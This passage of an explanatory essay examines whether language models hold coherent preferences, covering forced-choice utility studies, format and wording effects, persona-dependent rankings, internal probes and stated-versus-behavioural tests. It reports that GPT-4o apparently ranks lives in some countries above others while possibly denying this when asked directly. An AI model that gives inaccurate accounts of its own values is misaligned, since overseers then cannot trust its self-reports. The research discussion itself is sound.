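Forced choice causes the same problem with language models as with people. Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o values lives in some countries far above lives in others, though the model may deny this if asked directly. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued later in 2025 that such results depend heavily on the format of the question, including whether the model is allowed to give a neutral answer.

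More recent tests also drop the assumption that a single ranking with noise describes the answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compares answers about city populations, radioactive half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas, while varying order, wording and labels. It reports that a mixture of several rankings predicts the answers better than a single ranking does. If so, the models resemble the professor whose ranking depended on her timetable. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies two standards to a single ranking. The weak standard requires a model to choose in line with the ranking at least half the time for every pair, and the strict one at least 90 per cent. A model that follows its ranking 60 per cent of the time for every pair meets only the weak standard, and it would be a stretch to say that it holds those values firmly.

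### From answers to conduct

Even perfectly coherent answers don't show whose preferences they express. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer as various American politicians. The correlation between the utilities it produced for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, while the correlation for Sanders and Donald Trump was 0.13. One model can therefore produce different rankings depending on the character it is told to play. The ranking it gives without such an instruction may belong to another character, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. An interpreter like Davidson might still attribute that ranking to the assistant if the assistant appears in nearly everything the model does.

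Functionalists would look for an inner state that affects more than the answers to a questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, and did so better in larger models. This shows that the information is present, but to learn whether the model uses it, one would have to change that activity and see whether the choices changed. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. The two methods therefore agree to some extent, but both rely on asking a model what it would choose.

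In 2025, Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared what models said they preferred with where they went in a virtual environment and which topics they chose to talk about. They also varied what the models gained or lost by choosing each option. Stated preferences correlated with behaviour, more strongly in some models and conditions than in others, but answers to a questionnaire about well-being changed when the researchers reworded it without changing its meaning. A model that reliably gives up something else to reach a topic it has ranked highly has a disposition of the kind Guala calls a preference. If a model's answers change with the wording, it resembles people who put a higher price on one bet but choose the other, and a researcher who reports its preferences has to say how she measured them.
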